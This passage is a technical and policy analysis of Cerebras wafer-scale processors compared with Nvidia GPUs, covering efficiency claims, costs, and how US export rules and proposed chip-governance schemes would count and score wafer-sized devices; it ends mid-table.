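*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) concludes that the CS-3 has about 7 times the 16-bit performance per watt of H100 systems and 2.15 times that of systems with the B200, a Blackwell GPU. These figures come from specifications, not tests, and the specifications use different methods of counting operations.

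The comparison uses Cerebras's sparse rate but the H100's dense rate. It lists 24 B200s at 108 petaflop/s, or 4.5 per GPU. That is twice the B200's dense rate of 2.25 and matches Nvidia's sparse figure. The table therefore uses three different bases for its rates. The version below uses dense rates throughout and keeps the original power figures. The CS-3's dense rate is the same at 8 bits as at 16.

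| Rack | Published 16-bit rate, petaflop/s | Dense 16-bit rate, petaflop/s | Power, kW | Dense 16-bit, petaflop/s per kW | Dense 8-bit, petaflop/s per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 CS-3s | 250 | 31 | 46 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 32 H100s | 32 | 32 | 41.6 | 0.77 | 1.5 |
| 24 B200s | 108 | 54 | 42.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

At 16 bits, the CS-3's advantage over the H100 in performance per watt becomes a 12% deficit, and it achieves a little over half the B200's performance per watt. At 8 bits, its performance per watt is less than half the H100's and about a quarter of the B200's. An Amazon press release about its work with Cerebras includes Cerebras's statement that its wafer "uses a fraction of the power per unit compute", but for dense arithmetic the wafer uses more power per unit of compute than either GPU.

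The same comparison also divides performance per watt by the price of the rack. Even with the sparse figures for Cerebras, the B200 scores about 1.5 to 3 times as high on this measure. But the measure makes little sense. Two identical racks have the same performance per watt as one but cost twice as much, so they would score half as high. Performance per dollar and performance per watt are more useful as separate numbers.

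None of this shows which machine uses less energy to run a model, because peak arithmetic matters mainly for prefill. For prefill, the dense figures agree with Argonne's results.

### Two claims for the CS-4

In its launch announcement, Cerebras (2026) says that the CS-4 produces more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, and that this is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs. At that ratio, the GPU service would produce about 147 tokens per second. Cerebras attributes the comparison to Artificial Analysis and its own tests, but The Next Web notes that Cerebras doesn't name the GPU systems.

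A 30-fold speed advantage over an ordinary GPU service is believable. Xie and colleagues expect about 4,000 tokens per second from the CS-4 on frontier models and 100 to 200 from Blackwell, a ratio of 20 to 40. The advantage would be much smaller over a GPU server tuned to serve one user quickly. Nvidia reached 1,038 tokens per second with eight Blackwells on Maverick, which uses about three times as many weights per token as gpt-oss-120b. Xie and colleagues also point to TileRT, newer software that lowers a GPU cluster's total output to give each user faster responses.

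The CS-4 may not have doubled its predecessor's speed on this model, either. Its 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b is a little under 50% more than the 3,000 Cerebras was already advertising in 2025. Doubling the clock speed doesn't shorten every delay, and sending data between wafers still takes microseconds.

The second claim is that the CS-4 has up to 10 times more throughput per watt than the CS-3. The Next Web suggests that the claim has a plausible starting point because a CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as comparable GPU racks, but a comparison with GPUs doesn't show how much the CS-4 improves on the CS-3. Xie and colleagues see "at best a slight improvement" in the hardware's performance per watt.

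Both statements can be true because throughput depends on the speed that each user gets. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, and as the speed approaches the hardware's limit, total output falls towards zero. A system with a higher limit then looks better by an enormous factor. Suppose, for illustration, that output per watt falls in a straight line:

output per watt = 1 − speed per user / maximum speed

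Suppose also that the CS-3 can produce at most 2,000 tokens per second and the CS-4 at most 4,000, and that both have the same output per watt when speed doesn't matter.

| Speed per user, tokens/s | CS-3 output per watt | CS-4 output per watt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,800 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 1,900 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 10.5 |

The real curves aren't straight, but GPU tests show the same effect. Xie and colleagues describe measurements in which Nvidia's GB300 rack achieves 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second per user.

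Part of the claimed gain may also come from other hardware. Cerebras attributes it to the "CS-4 solution", and separately claims a fivefold gain from running prefill on GPUs. Multiplied by a twofold gain at a fixed high speed, that would give a tenfold gain. Cerebras doesn't say whether it calculated the figure this way, and cites only "internal benchmarking and projections" as the source. To judge the claim, a buyer would need to know the speed per user, the lengths of the prompts and answers, and whether the power figure includes the GPUs.

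### What the same money buys

Estimates of the CS-3's price differ widely. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* puts it at $2 million to $3 million. Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as roughly equal to $1 million of GPU hardware. They estimate that 40 systems cost more than $20 million, or about $500,000 each, which is slightly more than their estimate for the parts. Cerebras has published no price for the CS-4, but Xie and colleagues think its parts could cost about as much per wafer as the CS-3's, because simpler assembly offsets the cost of extra power and cooling.

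The $1 million comparison is between one wafer and 16 GPUs. If the GPUs are GB300s, the WSE-3 has about 160 times their combined memory bandwidth, while they have about 100 times its memory capacity and 2.6 times its dense 16-bit computing rate. At the same price, the Turbo would double the wafer's bandwidth and computing rate but not its memory capacity.

A rough estimate of total output is possible for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights take up 800 GB at 4 bits. Xie and colleagues say that 24 CS-3s cost about the same as five GB300 racks. The 24 wafers would have 256 GB left for KV caches. The GPUs have far more memory than that, but can't use all of it at a reasonable speed. To give each user 100 tokens per second, a rack has 10 milliseconds to read the weights and every cache:

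576 TB/s × 0.01 s ≈ 5.8 TB

After storing the weights, each rack has about 5 TB left for caches, or 25 TB across all five. The GPUs could therefore serve nearly 100 times as many requests at once as the wafers. If the wafers run each request at 2,000 tokens per second, 20 times as fast as the GPUs, the GPUs would still produce about five times as many tokens in total. The ratio of computing power is similar, as the five racks have 4.8 times the dense 8-bit rate of the 24 wafers. Neither calculation includes communication delays, so the factor of five is only a rough estimate.

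On these figures, the wafers would earn as much as the GPUs only if customers paid about five times as much for each token. Some might. According to Xie and colleagues, Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model that originally ran 2.5 times as fast, and in April 2026 this mode accounted for 80% of SemiAnalysis's own spending on AI. Cerebras hasn't always charged so much for speed. Its 2025 price for gpt-oss-120b was $0.69 per million output tokens. At 3,000 tokens per second, a stream that never stopped would bring in:

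3,000 × 31.5 million seconds × $0.69 / 1 million ≈ $65,000 a year

The parts for the two CS-3s needed to hold the model cost about $900,000. To recover that cost, even before paying for electricity and staff, Cerebras would have to keep many streams running at once, although it also earns money from input tokens.

### Giving the prompt to a GPU

In the mixed systems that Cerebras has arranged with AMD and others, a GPU reads the prompt and sends the KV cache to the wafers, which write the answer. AMD (2026) said in July that pairing its Helios racks with Cerebras wafers would produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. According to a footnote, the companies modelled this result for Kimi K2.6 and compared the pair with wafers alone at a similar speed, so it doesn't show whether the pair is more efficient than GPUs alone.

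The combination was in production by November. In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, Talpade (2026), writing for the company, says the combination delivers five times as many tokens per megawatt without slowing the answers.

A gain of five is possible only if prefill had been using most of the wafers' energy. Let f be the share that prefill used, and g the energy that a GPU needs for the same prefill, relative to the wafer. The energy per request falls to:

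(1 − f) + g × f

For a fivefold gain, this has to equal 0.2. If the GPUs used no energy at all, f would have to be 80%. If they used an eighth as much as the wafers, roughly what the dense 8-bit rates of Vera Rubin and the CS-4 suggest, f would have to be 91%. It could be that high with coding agents, which send very long prompts and often get short answers. The gain would be much smaller with short prompts and long answers.

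Simulations by Hu and colleagues support pairing GPUs with wafers. They didn't connect the two machines, but fed separate measurements of them into SimAI, a simulator of GPU clusters. With prefill on the GPUs and decode on the wafers, the combined system could produce more than the total of the two working separately. The gain was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

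Sending the cache also takes a fast connection. For the larger model, Hu and colleagues calculate that each A100 would send at least 4.6 GB of cache per second and their whole cluster 150 GB per second, which is all of one CS-3's off-wafer bandwidth. But the calculation must assume larger caches than those of Llama-3-70B. At that model's 0.33 MB per token, an A100 would have to read 14,000 tokens per second to produce 4.6 GB of cache per second, about six times as many as its peak arithmetic rate allows. Newer models with compressed caches need much less bandwidth per token, but newer GPUs read prompts faster, which increases the bandwidth needed.

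Choosing the ratio of GPUs to wafers is a harder problem. Hu and colleagues chose the best ratio for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, then kept it for requests with other lengths, some of which gained nothing. If prompts grew to 4,000 tokens and answers stayed the same length, the GPUs would need at least four times as long for each request, and the wafers would be idle about three quarters of the time.

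Recent history supports Xie and colleagues' warning about fixing the ratio in advance. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, increased the demand for decode. Agents then reduced the work of prefill by reusing the caches of earlier prompts. An operator that buys a fixed mixture may have to keep it for five years or more. Hu and colleagues suggest letting whichever side is idle take some of the other's work. That would limit the waste, but the machines that switch would be doing the job they do less well. A large cloud service also serves many customers, so its mixture of requests should be steadier than any one customer's.

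Amazon has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, with its own Trainium chips doing the prefill. The ratio problem applies there as well.

### Evidence on training

There is little independent evidence on training. Hu and colleagues measured how busy the WSE-3 and the A100s were during training. The WSE-3 needed a batch size of about 32 to use most of its cores, while the A100s were fully used with much smaller batches. The researchers then simulated training in which the two machines split each batch and wait for each other before the next step.

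The results depend on batch size. With small batches, the slower machine holds up the faster one, so using one alone is better. With medium batches, sharing the work begins to help, but the best way to divide it keeps changing because the wafer becomes more efficient as its share grows. With large batches, both machines are fully busy, the best division stops changing, and their combined speed approaches but does not exceed the sum of their separate speeds. A customer that already owns both could therefore use hardware that would otherwise sit idle.

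Dividing the model by layers worked less well. In this arrangement, GPUs and wafers normally have to process micro-batches of the same size. The A100s didn't have enough memory for micro-batches that would fill the wafer, and no mixture beat the machines working alone. When the team let the wafer merge micro-batches from several groups of GPUs, the 7-, 13- and 35-billion-parameter models trained faster than on the wafer alone, but the 70-billion-parameter model did not.

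Hu and colleagues warn that their utilisation figures show trends within each machine and shouldn't be compared between machines. Their study therefore can't show which machine trains a model with less energy or at lower cost, and no public test seems to have shown this for a large model on current hardware.

Comparisons of memory capacity cannot replace tests of speed, energy and cost. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* calculates that a model of 10 trillion parameters would need the memory of 417 B200s but only one CS-3, because the CS-3 can keep the weights in external memory. The calculation leaves out the time needed for the arithmetic, as its authors acknowledge. With 20 training tokens per parameter, one CS-3 running at its full dense rate would take about 24,000 years to train the model.

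## How US export rules score a wafer-sized processor

US export rules use peak arithmetic rates to decide which processors need a licence, although these rates are a poor guide to how fast a wafer can answer a single user. Exporters must calculate one score for a chip's total computing rate and another for its rate per unit of area. The total score of Cerebras's WSE-3 is more than 40 times the limit, but its score per square millimetre is only about a quarter of an H100's. The scores also depend on what counts as one chip, which isn't obvious for a Dojo tile with 25 chips on one carrier.

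### What the rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods whose export may need a licence. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. The full text of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and the agency's 2026 rule on exports to China still relies on its definitions. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

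TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The datasheet rate in teraflop/s is twice that number, so TPP is the datasheet rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that reaches 300 teraflop/s at 16 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter has to use the highest score.

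Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. That area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the surface of the silicon. Nearly all processes from 16 nm onward use them. The DRAM in an HBM stack doesn't count, but SRAM on a processor die does, because the exporter must count the whole die.

For chips that can skip zeros, the rules count only the dense rate, which excludes Cerebras's advertised 125 petaflop/s. Apart from that restriction, the exporter is supposed to use the highest rate in the manufacturer's literature. Cerebras publishes no dense rate, so the scores below use the outside estimates of 12.5 to 15.6 petaflop/s.

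| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Category a is the stricter one. The 2025 text of the entry requires a licence to export chips in this category to any country. That requirement is part of the wider AI diffusion rule. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) cites the Commerce Department's announcement that it was rescinding the rule. Without the rule, exporters would still need licences for the countries on three older lists, which include China, Russia and most of the Gulf states.

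The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, had no density test. It covered a chip only if its links to other chips also had a combined bandwidth of at least 600 GB per second, counting both directions. The WSE-3 has only 300, so its slow off-wafer links, a serious weakness in practice, would have kept it out of the rule. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replaced the bandwidth test with the two categories in the table. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips.

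### Scores for a wafer, a tile and a GPU

On the higher estimate of its dense rate, the WSE-3 scores:

15,600 teraflop/s × 16 bits ≈ 250,000

250,000 / 46,225 mm² ≈ 5.4

The same method gives these scores for other devices:

| Device | Dense rate, petaflop/s | Bits | TPP | Logic area, mm² | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | 7.5 | 16 | 120,000 | 46,225 | 2.6 |
| WSE-3 | 12.5–15.6 | 16 | 200,000–250,000 | 46,225 | 4.3–5.4 |
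| WSE-3 Turbo | 25–31 | 16 | 400,000–500,000 | 46,225 | 8.7–10.8 |
| One D1 chip | 0.36 | 16 | 5,800 | 645 | 9.0 |
| Dojo tile | 9.05 | 16 | 145,000 | 16,125 | 9.0 |
| H100 | 0.99 | 16 | 15,800 | 814 | 19 |
| Rubin GPU | 35 | 4 | 140,000 | about 1,700 | about 80 |

The H100 figure agrees with Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, which gives a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, a later version of the H100 with the same processor silicon and faster memory. The Rubin area assumes two dies at the reticle limit and excludes Rubin's smaller dies. The tile's area excludes its 40 I/O dies. If Tesla made them with non-planar transistors, counting them would lower the tile's density.

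The WSE-3's total processing performance equals that of 13 to 16 H100s. A density limit alone would not cover it, however, because its performance density is below the limit of 5.92 on both estimates. It would reach that limit at 17.1 petaflop/s. Half of the wafer is SRAM, and if exporters could exclude that half from the area, the density would double to between 8.7 and 10.8, well over the limit.

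The Turbo gets the same doubling from its clock speed and exceeds the density limit on either estimate. Exceeding the limit does not affect the licence, since any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 is in category a regardless of density.

The density limit would matter if Cerebras cut up the wafer. Each of the WSE-3's 84 fields would have a TPP between 2,400 and 3,000 and the same density as the whole wafer, putting it in category b. Exporters can ship some category b chips without a licence under exceptions, one of which involves notifying the agency first. A field from a Turbo would stay in category a because its TPP would be between 4,800 and 5,900. Even if its TPP were slightly below 4,800, its density would be too high for category b.

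A limit on total performance therefore covers large devices even if their performance per unit of area is low, while a limit on performance density covers small, fast chips that buyers could combine. Neither limit measures how fast a chip reads its memory, which is the wafer's main advantage in decode.

Recent GPUs are approaching the wafer's total score. A single Rubin GPU scores 140,000, more than half as much as a WSE-3, with about one twenty-seventh of the silicon. At 16 bits it would score only 64,000, but its 8-bit and 4-bit rates have grown enough that each gives 140,000. Even if the WSE-3 ran 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, its TPP would be the same, because the halved bit length would cancel the gain.

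### One circuit or twenty-five

Entry 3A090 applies to integrated circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, in its August 2026 version, has four definitions that could fit a wafer-sized device:

| Term | Definition, in short |
|---|---|
| Monolithic integrated circuit | Circuit elements formed in or on one piece of semiconductor and impossible to separate |
| Multichip integrated circuit | Two or more monolithic circuits bonded to a common substrate |
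| Hybrid integrated circuit | Circuits joined by typical chipmaking methods, including at least one unencapsulated device, that people replace as a unit and can't normally take apart |
| Electronic assembly | Connected components that people replace as a unit and can normally take apart |

The WSE-3 is plainly a monolithic integrated circuit. Its cores are on one piece of silicon, and the definition has no size limit.

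The 25 D1s on a Dojo tile fit the second definition best, provided the carrier counts as a common substrate. They would be hard to classify as an electronic assembly, because a D1 can't normally be removed from the hardened carrier. The complete tile is more ambiguous because it also has power converters, a cooling system and connectors, some of which a technician could remove. It might therefore be an electronic assembly that contains one very large multichip circuit. The classification of SoW-X is uncertain for the same reason.

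The Bureau of Industry and Security's treatment of ordinary packages suggests that it would add up the scores of all the dies on a wafer-sized carrier. AMD's MI325X has eight compute dies, and Introl gives the whole package a TPP of 20,800. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the MI325X as an example of a product just below a limit of 21,000. If each die counted separately, the chip would be far below that limit. The definition of a multichip circuit does not distinguish by size, although a wafer-sized carrier is much larger than AMD's package.

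Whether the Dojo tile counts as one circuit or an assembly of 25 doesn't change whether an exporter needs a licence. As one circuit, it scores 145,000 and belongs in 3A090.a. As an assembly, it belongs in 4A090 because it contains D1 chips that each score 5,800, which is over the 4,800 limit. Each of SoW-X's 16 processors would almost certainly exceed the limit on its own.

The answer would matter for a tile made from weaker dies, such as 25 dies that each scored 1,500, below every threshold in 3A090. If the tile counted as one multichip circuit, it would score 37,500 and need a licence under category a, but if it counted as an assembly, entry 4A090 wouldn't apply because no chip in it would meet the limits. The MI325X example makes it more likely that the tile would count as one circuit, though a company could avoid the question by exporting the dies separately and having them joined abroad.

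### Counting transistors at the foundry

A January 2025 rule makes that much harder. It targets companies that manufacture and package chips for others, such as TSMC, because they may not know what a customer's design can do. When such a company exports a logic chip made at 16 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre processor in category a unless it can establish otherwise.

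It can do so in two main ways. An approved or authorised designer can vouch for the chip's TPP and density, or the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text has no higher figure for 2028).

To count the transistors, the company can multiply the area of each die by the most transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This may greatly overstate the count, so a company with a borderline chip can count from the design file instead. The company then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the final package, which largely avoids the question of whether a system-on-wafer is one circuit or many.

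The WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors, 133 times the basic ceiling of 30 billion. Each of its fields has about 48 billion. At the wafer's average density, 30 billion transistors fit in 347 square millimetres, about 63% of one field. Each D1 die has 50 billion transistors, so the 25 in a Dojo tile have 1.25 trillion, not counting the tile's I/O dies.

The presumption classifies all of these devices correctly, since they do belong in category a. It has little effect on Cerebras, because TSMC ships the wafers from Taiwan to the United States, and the export rules don't treat a shipment into the United States as an export. When Cerebras sells a system abroad, it has to classify the system by TPP, because the presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies.

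The higher ceiling for packages without HBM makes less sense for SRAM-based processors. HBM is a reasonable sign that an ordinary chip is meant for AI, but a chip that keeps its data in SRAM can be very fast without it. But the extra allowance is at most 10 billion transistors, so a designer couldn't gain much from it.

The presumption matters more for small dies that a customer wants to combine. At the H100's density, a die with a TPP just under 1,600 would measure about 82 square millimetres and have around 8 billion transistors. No threshold in 3A090 would apply to it. A hundred such dies on one carrier would match the TPP of ten H100s.

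A foundry can't use a low transistor count to clear loose dies for assembly in China. The chip must first be put in its final package, either by the foundry outside China or by an approved company. An authorised designer could still vouch for the dies, but a designer with a Chinese parent company can't be authorised. A buyer can link separately packaged dies on a circuit board, but loses the short, dense connections that make a wafer-sized carrier worthwhile.

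The foundry rule has a gap for dies with planar transistors made on processes older than 16 nm. These dies aren't "applicable advanced logic" chips, so their transistors aren't counted. Their area doesn't count towards the applicable die area either, which at least stops a designer from using cheap old silicon to lower a chip's performance density. Their arithmetic still counts towards TPP.

### A memory limit that leaves out SRAM

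The Bureau of Industry and Security normally presumes that it will deny a licence to export chips of this kind to China and Macau. Since January 2026, it has instead considered applications for exports from the United States case by case if the product has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. According to Introl, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, so it meets both limits.

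An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test samples from each shipment, exports to China can't exceed half of what the applicant has shipped to US customers, and the buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely. The WSE-3 wouldn't qualify even if these conditions were met, because its TPP is 10 to 12 times the limit.

The WSE-3 would probably fall below the other limit, which is on total DRAM bandwidth. That total includes bandwidth to HBM in the package and to any other DRAM the chip can reach, except traffic already counted under its general external connections. The CS-3's DRAM is in a separate server that the wafer reaches over its network links, so the WSE-3's total is probably zero. Its SRAM doesn't count, although it delivers 21 petabytes per second, about 3,200 times the bandwidth that the limit allows for DRAM.

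The laboratory has to confirm a chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, DRAM capacity inside the package, and bandwidth to other hardware. The WSE-3 would look weaker than an H200 on every figure except TPP. It has no DRAM in its package, and its outside connections carry 300 GB per second in both directions, compared with 900 for the H200's NVLink. But the wafer reads its own memory more than 4,000 times as fast as the H200 reads its HBM.

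A smaller SRAM-based chip could stay within both numerical limits. One twelfth of a WSE-3, a strip of seven fields, would score about 20,800 on the higher estimate. It would meet the DRAM bandwidth limit because it has no DRAM, although its SRAM bandwidth of 1.75 petabytes per second would be about 270 times that limit. Cerebras doesn't sell such a strip, and a large model would need a great many of them because each would have only 3.7 GB of memory.

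Nvidia's Groq 3 chips are a more practical example. Judging from the specifications of a full rack, each performs about 1.23 petaflop/s at 8 bits:

1,230 × 8 ≈ 9,800

That is less than half the TPP limit, while each chip's SRAM delivers 150 TB per second, 23 times the DRAM limit of 6,500 GB per second. The rack also contains ordinary DRAM, but its bandwidth per chip is far below that limit. For a single user, a rack of these chips would decode much faster than H200s with a similar total TPP.

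The Groq chip may still not qualify. The rule's summary restricts the policy to products that were commercially available in the United States when the agency published it, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher reads it the same way. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology only in December 2025, so the new chip was almost certainly not on sale by then. However, the amended paragraphs of the regulation contain no such date, and instead require figures for US sales and cap exports relative to those sales. If the agency applied only those paragraphs, a newer SRAM chip with enough American customers could meet the technical tests, though it would still need a licence, which the agency could refuse.

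The definition of a circuit would matter here, although it doesn't for the basic licence requirement. If a Dojo tile is one circuit, its score of 145,000 leaves it under the presumption of denial. If it is an assembly of 25 separate circuits, each D1 scores 5,800, well below 21,000. The example is hypothetical, since Tesla never sold the tile. SoW-X would exceed the DRAM limit under either definition, because its memory could deliver about 12.8 TB per second for each processor.

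If Cerebras stacks DRAM on the processor in the CS-6, as it plans to, the rule will count that DRAM's bandwidth. A wafer with slower memory would then score higher than today's wafer.

### Sales to Abu Dhabi

The licence rules have mattered to Cerebras mainly because of two customers in the United Arab Emirates. The Next Web reports that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence together provided about 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025.

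The first version of 3A090 was directed at China and didn't apply to shipments to the Emirates. The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including the Emirates, and removed a bandwidth threshold that Cerebras's wafers would not have met. Both the WSE-2 and the WSE-3 exceeded the rule's limit many times over. A system containing either one would need a licence as a computer under 4A090.

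But Cerebras can sell to G42 without exporting anything. The first supercomputers it built for G42, starting in 2023, were in California, where it needed no licence to install them, and G42 could use them over the internet. The share of revenue from Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't measure how many wafers went to the Emirates, though it reflects Cerebras's exposure to a change in US policy towards a single country, at least until OpenAI's contract begins to provide most of its revenue.

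Although the presumption of denial for China doesn't apply to the Emirates as a whole, it would apply to a company there whose parent is based in China, wherever the chips were going. The agency therefore has a reason to look at who owns and uses a system as well as where it is located.

### Joining older dies in China

A Chinese company that can't buy the best chips might see a wafer-sized carrier as a way around the export limits. The company could make many older-generation dies in China, test them and join enough to match a few modern GPUs.

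Some of the most detailed designs for such processors come from Chinese universities. One, simulated by Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua, uses a carrier 198 mm on a side. They estimate that wafer-scale chips have about six times the bandwidth between dies that Nvidia's NVLink provides between GPUs, with a fifth of the delay.

The simulations assume equal computing power in the comparison with Nvidia's GB300, so they don't test whether dies made on an older process can catch up. The assumption is a sensible way to isolate the benefit of better links, but a designer limited to an older process couldn't make dies that fast in the same area.

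The D1 gives a better idea of what older silicon could do, because China's largest foundry, SMIC, can also make 7 nm chips. Suppose designers filled the whole usable area of a wafer, about 40,000 square millimetres, with chips like the D1:

40,000 / 645 ≈ 62 chips

62 × 0.362 ≈ 22 petaflop/s

In 16-bit arithmetic, the wafer would equal about 23 H100s, or between five and six Rubin GPUs. Its total processing performance (TPP) would be about 360,000, higher than the WSE-3's. So joining older dies can easily overcome a limit on the total performance of a single device.

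The main drawback is power use. At 400 watts each, the 62 chips would draw 25 kW, while 23 H100s draw 16 kW including their memory. The wafer compares much worse with Rubin at 8 bits, because Tesla lists the same rate for the D1 in its 8-bit format as at 16 bits. The wafer's 22 petaflop/s would then match only 1.3 Rubin GPUs, which draw about 4 kW including their share of the rack's other equipment. A Chinese design could have faster 8-bit circuits than the D1, but its transistors would still be less efficient.

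The calculation also leaves no room for DRAM. If processors covered 40% of the area, as they do in the published SoW-X design, only about 25 of the chips would fit, the same number as on the Dojo tile. Together they would match nine H100s.

Memory would also pose a legal problem. In one design that Wang and colleagues simulated, each die has 96 GB of DRAM. A separate category, 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre of its package. An HBM4 stack that delivers 2,560 GB per second from a package of about 120 square millimetres provides about 21 GB per second per square millimetre. That is about ten times the limit, so a supplier under US jurisdiction would need a licence to send it to China. The category doesn't apply to HBM already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, but the processor then has to meet the other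 limits.

An SRAM-only design like Cerebras's would not need HBM. The 7 nm WSE-2 held nearly as much data as the WSE-3, so an older process limits a wafer's memory less than its arithmetic. A model the size of Kimi K3 would still take about 60 such wafers.

Joining dies also does not increase their supply. A carrier with 62 processors uses as many good dies as 62 separate packages, and more if some bonds fail. A system-on-wafer can help a country that can make only a limited number of advanced wafers get more work out of each die by reducing communication time. However, a less efficient process could easily cancel out that gain.

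A Chinese company that designs, manufactures and joins the dies in China doesn't have to import the processor, so a limit on the TPP of imported chips can't stop it. Controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment would affect such a project much more directly.

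## What should count as one governable chip

Under US export rules, a wafer-sized processor scores so high that it needs a licence however officials count its parts. The choice of unit matters more to proposals for governing hardware after its sale, which require someone to identify each device, find it and sometimes stop it from running. Most of these proposals call the device a chip. That works for an H100, but an official could reasonably count a Dojo tile as 1 chip or 25.

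### What the proposals require

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where the rules require one, a valid operating licence, a digital key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically. It would also provide remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere verify what software the chip is running.

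Such a licence applies to one particular chip, so the chip needs an identity that its owner can't copy or change. CNAS adds that governments would have to track who owns the chips and, in some cases, inspect them for tampering. Both tasks depend on knowing how many chips there are.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would let an AI developer prove, for example, how much computation a training run used without revealing the model. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) divide the hardware into a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI processor and checks that the rules are followed, and a secure enclosure, which protects both processors from tampering. Before a job starts, the operator declares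 which devices will exchange data, and only those devices receive each other's encryption keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using such control to limit how many AI processors an operator can connect.

The same work proposes hardware that reports its location. One method is to send the device a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the device is at most 1,500 km away. The device has to sign the reply with a secret key, or a different machine could reply in its place.

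A governable unit needs a stable identity, a known quantity of computing power, a location that someone can check, and a secure component that can report or restrict the unit's use. It also has to be hard to split or combine with others. If an owner can remove a processor and run it elsewhere, the identity left behind no longer tracks that processor. A limit on each unit also achieves little if an owner can join many small units into one large machine.

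### The Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, giving the last approval they needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither passed the defence bill nor released its final text.

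*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Michigan congressman Huizenga offered in June 2026, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips haven't gone to prohibited destinations. The department could accept on-site audits, timed signals, or attestations from a US company that keeps continuous control of the hardware. It could also keep a record of each product's location and current user. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

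The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or hardware changes for checking location. It therefore deals mainly with identity and location and leaves out the operating licence that CNAS proposes.

Its unit is an "integrated circuit, computer, or other product" in certain export categories. That wording covers all the designs in this comparison but doesn't specify how many products each one contains. A WSE-3 is an integrated circuit and the CS-3 around it is a computer, so a literal record would list two products. An NVL72 would have at least 73 entries, one for each GPU and one for the rack.

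The amendment also excludes central processing units and other microprocessors "that are not graphics processing units or similar products". This exclusion could be read to cover the WSE-3, which isn't a GPU and whose cores each run their own program, much as CPU cores do. The department would almost certainly treat it as a similar product, since Cerebras sells it for AI data centres, but clearer wording would avoid the argument.

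Companies disagree about whether the tracking would work even for GPUs. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

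### Four ways to count

The table counts processors in four possible units. It assumes that the WSE-3 is in a CS-3 and that the NVL72 is the Vera Rubin version. A sealed system is a complete machine, including its power and cooling, that the maker has sealed. TSMC has published no computing rate for SoW-X. The lower figure for SoW-X assumes 16 processors, each as fast as one die of Nvidia's B200, and the upper figure assumes that it has 40 times the computing power of a current package, as TSMC promises.

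| Unit | WSE-3 | Dojo tile | SoW-X | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
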